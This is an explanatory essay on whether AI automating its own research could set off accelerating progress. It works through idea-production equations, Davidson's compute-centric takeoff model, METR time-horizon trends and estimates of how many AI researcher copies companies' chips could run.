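# How AI-driven compute growth and AI-driven research feed each other as research is automated

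## Background: how compute and research feed each other

AI companies now use their own models to do a growing share of their research. That research needs computing power, or compute, which is the arithmetic that large banks of specialised chips perform. Both training and running a model take compute. When the models improve the software or the chips, each dollar buys more useful compute, and therefore more and better AI researchers. Economists and computer scientists have worked for decades on whether this feedback loop would make AI progress keep accelerating or would weaken with each cycle.

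In a hypothetical turn of the loop, a company doubles its stock of chips and uses some of them to train a larger model. The new model can find the fault in a failed experiment, which previously required an engineer. On other chips, the company runs twice as many copies of the model as it could before. The copies write code, launch small test runs and read the results day and night. After a few months, they find a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computation, and a way to fit more copies on each chip. Meanwhile, copies at a chip designer develop a layout that yields 20% more arithmetic per dollar. The next model is therefore stronger and cheaper to run, customers pay more for it, and the company spends the money on more chips.

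Those figures are invented, but AI already does some of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1% of the research and development at the AI company Anthropic in March 2026 and 26% in August.

### The separate links

Each step in the story can be strong or weak regardless of the others, so it helps to take them apart.

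Training compute is the computation that goes into creating a model, here mostly the largest single training run. It affects which tasks AI can do at all. Better software stretches it, and for this reason forecasters count effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by software efficiency. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, breaks the effective compute of the largest run into three factors:

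$$\text{effective training compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{computation per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

The automated share, which is the fraction of tasks in a given kind of work that AI can do, rises with the product. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and other weightings give different results. The share of AI research tasks also differs from the share of all office work.

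Running compute, which most papers call inference compute, is the computation used to operate finished models. It limits how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that if models reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. Experiment compute, the third use, goes into testing research ideas and competes for the same chips.

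Research labour then improves software and hardware, at very different speeds. Better software raises effective compute for both training and running models. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately. A better chip has to go through manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. The loop's generation time is how long one full turn takes.

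The widest loop runs through money, as better models earn more revenue, which companies can spend on chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains that the return may be more than proportional because doubling a company's compute doubles the number of copies it can rent out and also makes each copy better, since the compute available for training doubles too. This loop would still run, though more slowly, if people did all the research.

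A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR draws these links as arrows on a graph in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1% better software makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable models speed up software research by 0.5%, then 1% better software speeds up software research by 0.4%. An elasticity near zero anywhere in the loop therefore brings the strength of the whole loop near zero, however strong the other links are.

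### The law of idea production

The hardest link to pin down is the one from research effort to progress. Most models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe whole economies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here *A* is the level of a technology, for instance software efficiency, and *Ȧ* is the amount by which it improves per unit of time. *L* is research input, which for the moment means the number of researchers at work, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is easier to think about:

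$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. When λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. When λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 1.41, because some of them chase the same idea and others wait for a colleague's result.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances, an effect called "fishing out". If β is zero, a given team improves the technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. If β is 1, the same team's annual percentage improvement halves each time the technology doubles.

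Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In the second equation, growth holds steady only if *L* to the power λ rises exactly as fast as *A* to the power β, so when research input doubles, the technology doubles λ/β times.

A high β is easy to overinterpret, because research productivity can fall steeply while each doubling of research effort still produces several doublings of the technology. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That increase is only a little over four doublings of research effort, while chip density, doubling every two years or so, doubled about twenty times over the four decades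 studied. This puts r near 5. Davidson's fit to spending on hardware research also gives about 5, compared with roughly 1.25 for software.

### When one input runs short

A single *L* combines several research inputs, including human judgment, AI labour and experiments, so it cannot show what happens when one becomes abundant and another does not.

If someone spends half an hour washing dishes by hand and another half hour drying them, a machine that washes ten times as fast cuts the total from 60 minutes to 33. A machine that washes instantly cuts it to 30, and only faster drying can reduce it further.

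Economists describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. This differs from the elasticity of an arrow, which relates an input to an output. The elasticity of substitution between washing speed and drying speed is one half. When it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits output, and adding more of the other input raises output less and less. At exactly 1, output has no ceiling, and each further 1% of an input raises output by the same fraction of a percent. Above 1, increasing the plentiful input can sustain growth on its own.

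Much of the disagreement about AI research comes down to the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If a fixed set of experiments limits a million AI researchers the way drying time limits laundry even with an instant washing machine, most of their labour goes to waste. Cunningham and colleagues list one attempt to estimate this elasticity, and they call its findings inconclusive.

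### From Good to Davidson

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

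"Unquestionably" is too strong. Grant that every machine builds a better successor: it doesn't follow that the improvements come faster and faster. They may shrink, or take longer each time. The law of idea production makes the gap in the argument exact. Let AI do all the research on software while the stock of chips, *C*, stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so Ord sets research input equal to *C* times *A*. Putting that into the growth equation gives

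$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of software multiplies the pace of progress by 2 to the power λ, because it enlarges the workforce, and divides it by 2 to the power β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Progress therefore speeds up with each doubling if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r is 0.5, and each doubling of software cuts the pace of progress to 71% of what it was. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third takes 2, and the tenth takes almost 23. Every generation builds a better one, as Good supposed, but progress keeps slowing. If β is 0.25 instead, r is 2. Ideas still get harder to find, but each doubling takes only 84% as long as the one before it, and the endless series of doublings adds up to 6.3 years. This growth is explosive, meaning that the equations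 reach infinity at a finite date. In reality, some limit would end it earlier.

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, an r above 1 makes acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as human researchers do not grow. Good's conclusion needs the extra premise that r is above 1. That may well be true for software, where Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty.

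Ord adds a complication that supports Good's view. The equation describes an explosion of labour, because *A* makes researchers cheaper to run but no more intelligent. An AI workforce could also work on making its successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that was more productive. Ord therefore treats the model as something like a lower bound.

Twenty years after Good, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) quantified a feedback loop through hardware in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the rate of this fall was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Machines as capable as human computer scientists would enlarge that community. Once there were as many of these machines as human computer scientists, costs would halve every two years, so the same budget would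 buy still more machines. If annual spending stayed fixed at the amount needed to buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, the combined community in his model would reach infinite size after about 11 years.

Solomonoff did not believe the model's prediction of infinity, and wrote that such results usually mark the point where the equations break down. The model's weakest assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially, which rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past". In the notation above, the model has λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that research effort is not duplicated and ideas do not get harder to find. The evidence on chip research from Bloom and colleagues rules out β = 0, so the estimate of 11 years is too short even if the rest of the model is right.

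Serious economic work on this question began with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017). The paper divides research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks. If machines take over one more batch of tasks and then stop, research gets a one-time boost, but the remaining human tasks limit progress, and long-run growth returns to its old rate as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently higher, because a fixed number of people work on a shrinking set of tasks and the effort on each rises exponentially. If machines do every task, the model's equations can reach infinity in finite time.

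Aghion and colleagues also noted that this could be prevented, even under full automation, if ideas get harder to find, and they distinguished two reasons why that happens. First, human researchers must learn more and more before they reach the frontier. AI might escape that burden, since it can take in far more of what is already known. Second, the good ideas run out, and there AI has no advantage. It may fix a problem with the fishermen, they wrote, but "it would not change what is in the pond". If they are right, values of β measured on human researchers may be somewhat too pessimistic for AI researchers, though nobody knows by how much.

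These models did not include training runs. Solomonoff counted machines of a given ability, and Aghion and colleagues had the automated share of tasks rise on a schedule set outside the model. Davidson's 2023 model linked the compute used to train AI with the compute used to run it. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, converts that into the share of tasks AI can perform, and checks whether there is enough compute to run AI in place of the people who do those tasks. The resulting AI labour goes into software research, hardware research and the wider economy, which raises all three factors in the formula for effective training compute for the next step. In the median simulation, AI took about three years to go from being able to take over 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to take over all of them.

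Davidson's model needed many assumptions to connect all its parts. It assumes that enough compute could have trained human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, so later software progress only reduces the compute required. It also leaves out data as an input and ignores the delay between developing a system and deploying it.

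## Training compute and the share of research tasks AI can do

A larger training run strengthens the feedback loop only if the resulting model can take over work that people did before. Modellers therefore need a way to estimate the share of research tasks AI can automate at a given level of effective training compute. Davidson's 2023 method starts from guesses about how much compute each task requires, while a method from October 2026 starts from tests of AI on tasks of known length.

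### Training requirements

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy assigns each cognitive task a training requirement, the smallest amount of effective compute needed to train an AI that can do it. The automated share is the fraction of tasks whose requirement the largest training run has met. A task counts only if AI can do it "readily", meaning that an organisation would profit from rearranging its work around the AI and could do so within a year if it made this a priority.

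Davidson states the training requirements in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication) and assumes 2020 algorithms. Davidson's best guess is that 10³² FLOP would train AI to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and that 10³⁶ FLOP, 10,000 times as much, would train it to do all of them. The simulation's code uses a fixed rule to set the other requirements from these two points, and under that rule AI can do half of all tasks at about 5 × 10³³ FLOP.

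Nobody can measure how much more training compute AI would need to do all tasks than to do 20% of them, so Davidson estimated the gap from indirect evidence. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which implies a gap of about 100,000 times. Trends in test scores pointed to a similar figure. Models seemed likely to need about 10,000 times as much compute to solve some language benchmarks as others, and paid work varies more than benchmarks do, which suggests a wider gap for work.

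Human brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score roughly 5 IQ points higher on average. Davidson extrapolates that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, though he admits this is a heroic extrapolation. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude. This is probably the weakest evidence, because AI abilities are far more uneven than people's. An AI that is hopeless at most jobs can still be excellent at a few tasks, so it can reach 20% of tasks early, which widens the gap.

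Davidson estimated that AI able to do all tasks would need four orders of magnitude more training compute than AI that can readily do 20% of them, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. The gap would be small if companies can hardly use an AI that does a third of someone's job, because an AI that can readily do 20% of all tasks would then already be close to doing whole jobs. It would exceed five orders of magnitude if a model can learn month-long tasks only by practising on them, because each practice task would take over 100,000 times as long as a ten-second one.

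The length of the transition is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows. Davidson's simplest calculation leaves out all help from AI. In it, companies cross the first order of magnitude quickly by devoting a larger fraction of the world's AI chips to the largest training run, but that fraction soon reaches a ceiling. The other three orders of magnitude have to come from better software, better chips and more total spending, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so the whole crossing takes about eight years. A gap of two orders of magnitude would take only two or three years, because the shift of chips covers half of it. Help from AI makes either crossing faster.

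If the requirement for all tasks stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap makes the transition longer without delaying full automation. AI can do the first 20% of tasks sooner, and those systems then have more time to speed up research. Davidson also assumes that AI research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than tasks in the wider economy, so when AI can do 20% of economic tasks, it might already do 40% of research and development tasks.

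The spacing rule makes the simulation's dates for early automation depend partly on guesses about the last tasks to be automated. Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks require 10³⁹ FLOP, while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays at 10³². The rule then stretches the whole scale, and the requirement for the easiest 5% falls more than tenfold, even though the evidence concerned only the hardest tasks.

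After METR's assessment of research at Anthropic in November 2026, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought.

### From task length to automated share

METR's tests can replace some of this guesswork with data. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents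 are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), a study of whether software progress alone could keep accelerating, converts this horizon into a share of AI research tasks. The conversion assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. It weights tasks by the hours they take, so a ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. The automated share is then the fraction of all research hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon.

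To calculate that fraction, Tadepalli needs to know how research hours divide between short tasks and long ones. The answer is an assumption: above some length, the hours follow a Pareto tail. This means that each time the length doubles, the fraction of hours in tasks longer than that falls by the same factor. With α for the automated share and *h* for the horizon, the human share is

$$1-\alpha = \bar{F}_0\left(\frac{h}{h_0}\right)^{-k}$$

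Here *h*₀ is the task length at which the tail begins, *F̄*₀ is the fraction of hours in tasks longer than *h*₀, and *k* is the tail index. A high *k* means very long tasks take up few of the hours.

Tadepalli's central estimate of *k* is 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then multiplies the human share by 2 to the power −1.31, or 0.40, so it removes about 60% of the work that only people could do. Suppose people still do 50% of the research at a company. After one doubling they do 20%, after two doublings 8% and after three doublings 3%. The result depends heavily on *k*, for which Tadepalli uses a range from 0.52 to 1.87:

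| Tail index *k* | Human work removed by each doubling | Human share after one doubling, from 50% | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 35% | 24% | 17% |
| 1.31 | 60% | 20% | 8% | 3% |
| 1.87 | 73% | 14% | 4% | 1% |

The human share never reaches zero in this formula, however long the horizon becomes. Tadepalli accepts that the model doesn't suit a world where AI does all the research. Davidson's scale, by contrast, includes a point at which AI can do every research task.

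The evidence for *k* is thin. Tadepalli fits it to 96 METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions. The central fit begins at four hours, but only 15 of the tasks took longer than that, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit begins at one hour instead, *k* drops to 0.52, the bottom of the range. METR's staff also chose the tasks rather than sampling them from researchers' daily work, and they had practical reasons to avoid tasks that would take a paid professional three months.

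Tadepalli checks the figure against two other collections of tasks. A set of 246 real issues from open-source software projects gives 1.87, but METR had asked the developers to contribute issues of two hours or less, so long tasks are mostly missing. GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, gives 1.34, which is close to the original figure but counts every task equally, whatever its length. In an exact Pareto tail, weighting tasks by hours lowers the index by one, because long tasks then count for more. Weighted this way, GDPval implies 0.34, and each doubling would remove only about 21% of the remaining human work.

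METR's own tasks show signs of the same problem. When each task counts equally, the index is 1.74. If the tail were exactly Pareto, weighting the tasks by hours would give 0.74, but it gives 1.31. The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the collection has no very long tasks. The lower half of Tadepalli's range therefore deserves more weight than the central estimate suggests.

### How fast the horizon grows, and how much of that is compute

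When METR (2026) released its current set of tasks, it found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2023, and Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days for that period (95% confidence interval 107 to 161). At that pace, the human share would fall from 50% to 8% in about nine months.

Newer measurements are harder to interpret because the tests are nearly too easy for the best models. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A model released two and a half months earlier had a horizon of about five hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,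 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more robust than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts and others had none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this remains untested.

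The split between larger training runs and better software as drivers of growth in the horizon matters for the feedback loop because the two have different sources. Tadepalli uses an estimate by Parker Whitfill and colleagues that software accounts for 46% of this growth and training compute for the rest. The estimate assumes that the horizon grows in step with effective compute. The physical computation in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have multiplied its effect by about 3.6 a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, algorithms contribute 1.27 out of 2.77, or 46%. The uncertainty range is wide, from 31% to 71%, although two other methods give 40% and 52%.

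If training runs stopped growing but software kept improving at the same pace, the horizon would double every 285 days instead of every 131. People's share of the work would then take about 19 months to fall from 50% to 8%.

Even that may be too fast, because the two contributions are hard to separate. Some algorithms help only in large training runs. Tadepalli cites experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. If that holds for today's models, much of the 46% would disappear once training runs stopped growing. Davidson also takes this possibility seriously, though he counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic as evidence against it.

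Together, larger runs and better algorithms multiply effective training compute by about 16 a year, which would cover roughly 1.2 of the gap's four orders of magnitude each year. That is more than twice the average speed in Davidson's simplest calculation. Given how fast the horizon has grown since 2023, ten times as much effective compute makes it about five times as long.

With Tadepalli's central tail index, two orders of magnitude would then cut the human share from 80% to about 1%. With the lowest index in the range, four orders of magnitude would cut it to 3%. A gap as wide as Davidson's is therefore consistent with very long tasks making up much of the work. The comparison is inexact because one method weights tasks by economic value and the other by research hours.

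### From benchmark tasks to research

Both methods put all tasks in a single order of difficulty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. The time a task takes a human, for example, does not rise evenly with its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks become hardly any more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Above that, difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

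Leading models passed through the easy range of task lengths in roughly 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizon since 2023. But the horizon kept growing quickly after it passed 30 minutes. The Pareto tail also begins at four hours, where Fithian's curve is close to a straight line.

A model's horizon is not a sharp cutoff between the tasks it can and cannot do. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for delegating work, unless someone can check the results easily.

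Tadepalli replies that the success cutoff hardly affects the rate of automation, because horizons at 50% and 80% success have doubled equally fast. If a stricter standard shortens the horizon by a constant factor, it only delays each level of automation. If the horizon is four times too long, the forecast is two doublings too early, or about nine months at the recent pace.

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of work if their horizons grow equally fast. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

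The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes both the level and the growth rate of METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on that trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If those ratios were constant, the internal horizons would lag the trend by a little under two years. But Naam finds the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

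That is a serious challenge to the conversion, though the data cover only a few months. Naam also estimates the METR side of the comparison indirectly, from an index of other benchmark scores. If some of the internal tasks were impossible for anyone, they would lower the measured horizon however good the model was.

AI would probably score lower on real work than on METR's tasks. Those tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while researchers often have to decide what would count as success. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and the average task has about three. It reports that AI does worse on the messier tasks, and substantially worse when the scoring covers the overall quality of the work rather than only what an automatic test can check. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a task that takes them eight hours might take a team member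 much less.

For its November update, METR tested judgment more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own researchers' job. Its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success, which works well for code and mathematics but poorly when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction.

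Slow progress on judgment would both delay automation and limit how far it could go. If people still do 50% of the research hours, and 5 percentage points of that are judgment that AI isn't learning, then with Tadepalli's central index, two doublings of the horizon would reduce the human share to 12% instead of 8%. No number of doublings would reduce it below 5%. METR found similar trends in other fields, which gives some reason to doubt that any such work is permanently out of AI's reach. This evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the fields METR could test have clear right answers.

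How much a given share of automation raises output also depends on what people do after AI takes over part of their work. In both models, people move to the remaining tasks at once. In Davidson's account, if AI takes over half of the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other half, and output doubles as long as AI also doubles its own half. But a laboratory might have 50 people who write code and 50 who choose and interpret experiments. If AI takes over the coding and only 10 of the programmers are good at the other work, the effort on that work rises by 20% instead of 100%.

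Davidson's standard of "readily" allows a year for reorganising the work, which weakens this objection a little. Skilled people can retrain, and a laboratory can hire for the tasks that remain. But if AI's share of the research rises from 50% to 92% in nine months, as the central conversion implies, people would have to change jobs faster than most organisations have ever managed.

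## Running compute and the number of AI researchers

Once a model can do a research task, the amount of that work it does depends on how many copies a company can run and how much each copy gets done. Tadepalli treats this AI labour as a product:

$$\text{AI labour} = \text{running compute} \times \text{software efficiency}$$

Software efficiency here means research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli compares its growth to growth in the population of AI researchers.

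### Copies from a training cluster

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished a training run has enough chips to run a great many copies.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write one token, it uses each of its *N* active parameters (numbers that training adjusts) in one multiplication and one addition, or about 2*N* operations. Training takes about 6*N* operations per token, because the chips first run the model on the text, which takes about 2*N*, and then calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about 4*N*. A training run on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations.

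If the cluster finishes in time *T*, it performs 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. Dividing by the 2*N* operations needed to write a token gives the number of tokens it can write per second:

$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T}$$

The number of copies a company can run on its training cluster doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs more computation per token but also a proportionally larger cluster to train in the same time. Suppose the company trains on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The same chips can then generate about 10 million tokens a second, enough to run about 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

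*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, also puts the number at probably hundreds of thousands and expects it to reach many millions within a few years as models grow. In the formula, this growth comes from *D*. If developers train larger models on more text in the same time, the number of copies rises in proportion to the amount of text. Running the model more efficiently increases the number further.

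*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written in late 2025 by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, gives two ways to convert a model's tokens into human workdays. The first is based on how fast people think, which is about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on how many tokens a model uses to do the same work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, so it would need 800,000 to 8 million to match the person's day. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. By the second method, the 200,000 copies do the daily work of roughly 110,000 to 1.1 million people, on tasks the model can do.

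Epoch AI applied both rates to all the chips OpenAI used for running models, which it estimated could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. The first rate gave 80 million workers, and the second gave 2.4 to 24 million. Its combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Other researchers divide a company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, which gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI. The choice of exchange rate affects the estimate far more than any error in counting chips.

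### What lowers the number

Chips usually perform fewer operations per second when they run a model than when they train it, but the formula assumes the two rates are equal. In training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once. A running model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token. Serving many users together lets the chip use each fetch for all of them, but its arithmetic units are still idle much of the time. Epoch AI assumed in its estimate for OpenAI that running models used only 5% to 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic. If our company's cluster reached 40% of its peak in training but reaches 10% when running the model, it supports 50,000 copies instead of 200,000.

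Long contexts make this worse. A model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read or written and uses them to write each new one. With a longer context, the chip has to move more data and has less memory for other copies of the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how fast the world's stock of the main Nvidia Blackwell AI chips at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, and only 500 million with 128,000.

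Research agents tend towards the long end of that range. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions to measure how many agents a computer system can serve. In its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), the average request has about 27,000 tokens of input, and sessions can exceed 100,000.

Still, the fortyfold drop in Epoch AI's calculation probably overstates the loss for such agents. The calculation treats every request as new, so the chips must process the whole input before the model writes anything. An agent returns to the same files and notes for as many as 200 turns, and a well-designed system saves its earlier results and processes only what has changed. That takes some engineering. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, points out that the system must send each session back to the machines that hold its saved results or move the results quickly. Long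 contexts are also one reason that chips spend so much time waiting for memory, so applying the full penalties for both low utilisation and long contexts would count part of the loss twice.

Long reasoning reduces how much work each copy gets done. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, training by trial and error makes new tasks possible largely because models learn to use longer outputs well. The tasks AI has only just learned to do are therefore likely to take a lot of compute. Forethought considers a case in which an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second. If the ratio were 3,000 to 1, our 200,000 copies would do the work of about 67 experts. Forethought expects the compute needed to fall soon afterwards as efficiency improves.

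A company may also put several agents on one task, such as one to plan an experiment, one to write the code and three to look for mistakes. The extra agents can be well worth running, but they do not add separate workers. If chip utilisation is a quarter of the training level and each task uses five agents, 200,000 copies become 10,000 teams. By Epoch AI's rough count, all the leading AI companies together employed about that many people in late 2025, though the teams also work at night.

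### How fast the workforce grows

If the quality of each AI worker and the share of chips used to run them stay fixed, the AI workforce grows with total chip capacity and with the efficiency of running models. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that chip capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Tadepalli cites one estimate, from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, that running efficiency improves 3.2 times a year. Together, these rates would increase the workforce slightly more than tenfold a year, so the 200,000 copies would become about 2 million after one year and more than 20 million after two.

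The chip figure is probably too high for late 2026. In October, Epoch AI found that the capacity the world adds each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Emberson's trend includes the 2023 surge. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, and the workforce will grow eightfold a year instead of tenfold.

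Both figures measure chips by how fast they do arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into a number of H100s, Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, by comparing their rated speeds for 8-bit operations. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. But agents with long contexts also depend heavily on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data, and newer chips have improved more in these speeds than in arithmetic. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year when these speeds were included, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone. Multiplying 4.6 by 3.2 would give almost fifteenfold growth, but this may count some hardware gains twice, since the efficiency estimate allowed for only about a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar.

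A single company can differ greatly from these averages. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Inside OpenAI, the value of the coding agents that researchers use has recently doubled about once a month. At that rate it would grow over 4,000-fold in a year, so most of the growth must come from researchers taking a larger share of the company's chips, which cannot continue for long.

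### Why estimates of efficiency disagree

Estimates of software efficiency differ far more than estimates of chip growth. Some researchers base theirs on the prices companies charge. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and several levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. A later study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. The studies Tadepalli collects are meant to isolate software efficiency, and most concern training.

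| What the estimate tracks | Gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Running: price of GPT-4's level on science questions | 40× | Epoch AI |
| Running: cost of a fixed level of performance since 2023 | 13× | Epoch AI |
| Running: computation for a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2× | Tadepalli |
| Training: language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | Tadepalli |
| Training: GPT-2's level of text prediction, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | Cunningham and colleagues |
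| Training: image classification | 2.5× | Tadepalli |
| Training: language models, only gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1× | Tadepalli |

Apart from better software, prices fall because chips improve and because competition can cut profit margins. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year. Dividing the 13-fold fall in cost by 1.49 to remove the effect of better chips leaves an almost ninefold fall, still nearly three times the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues.

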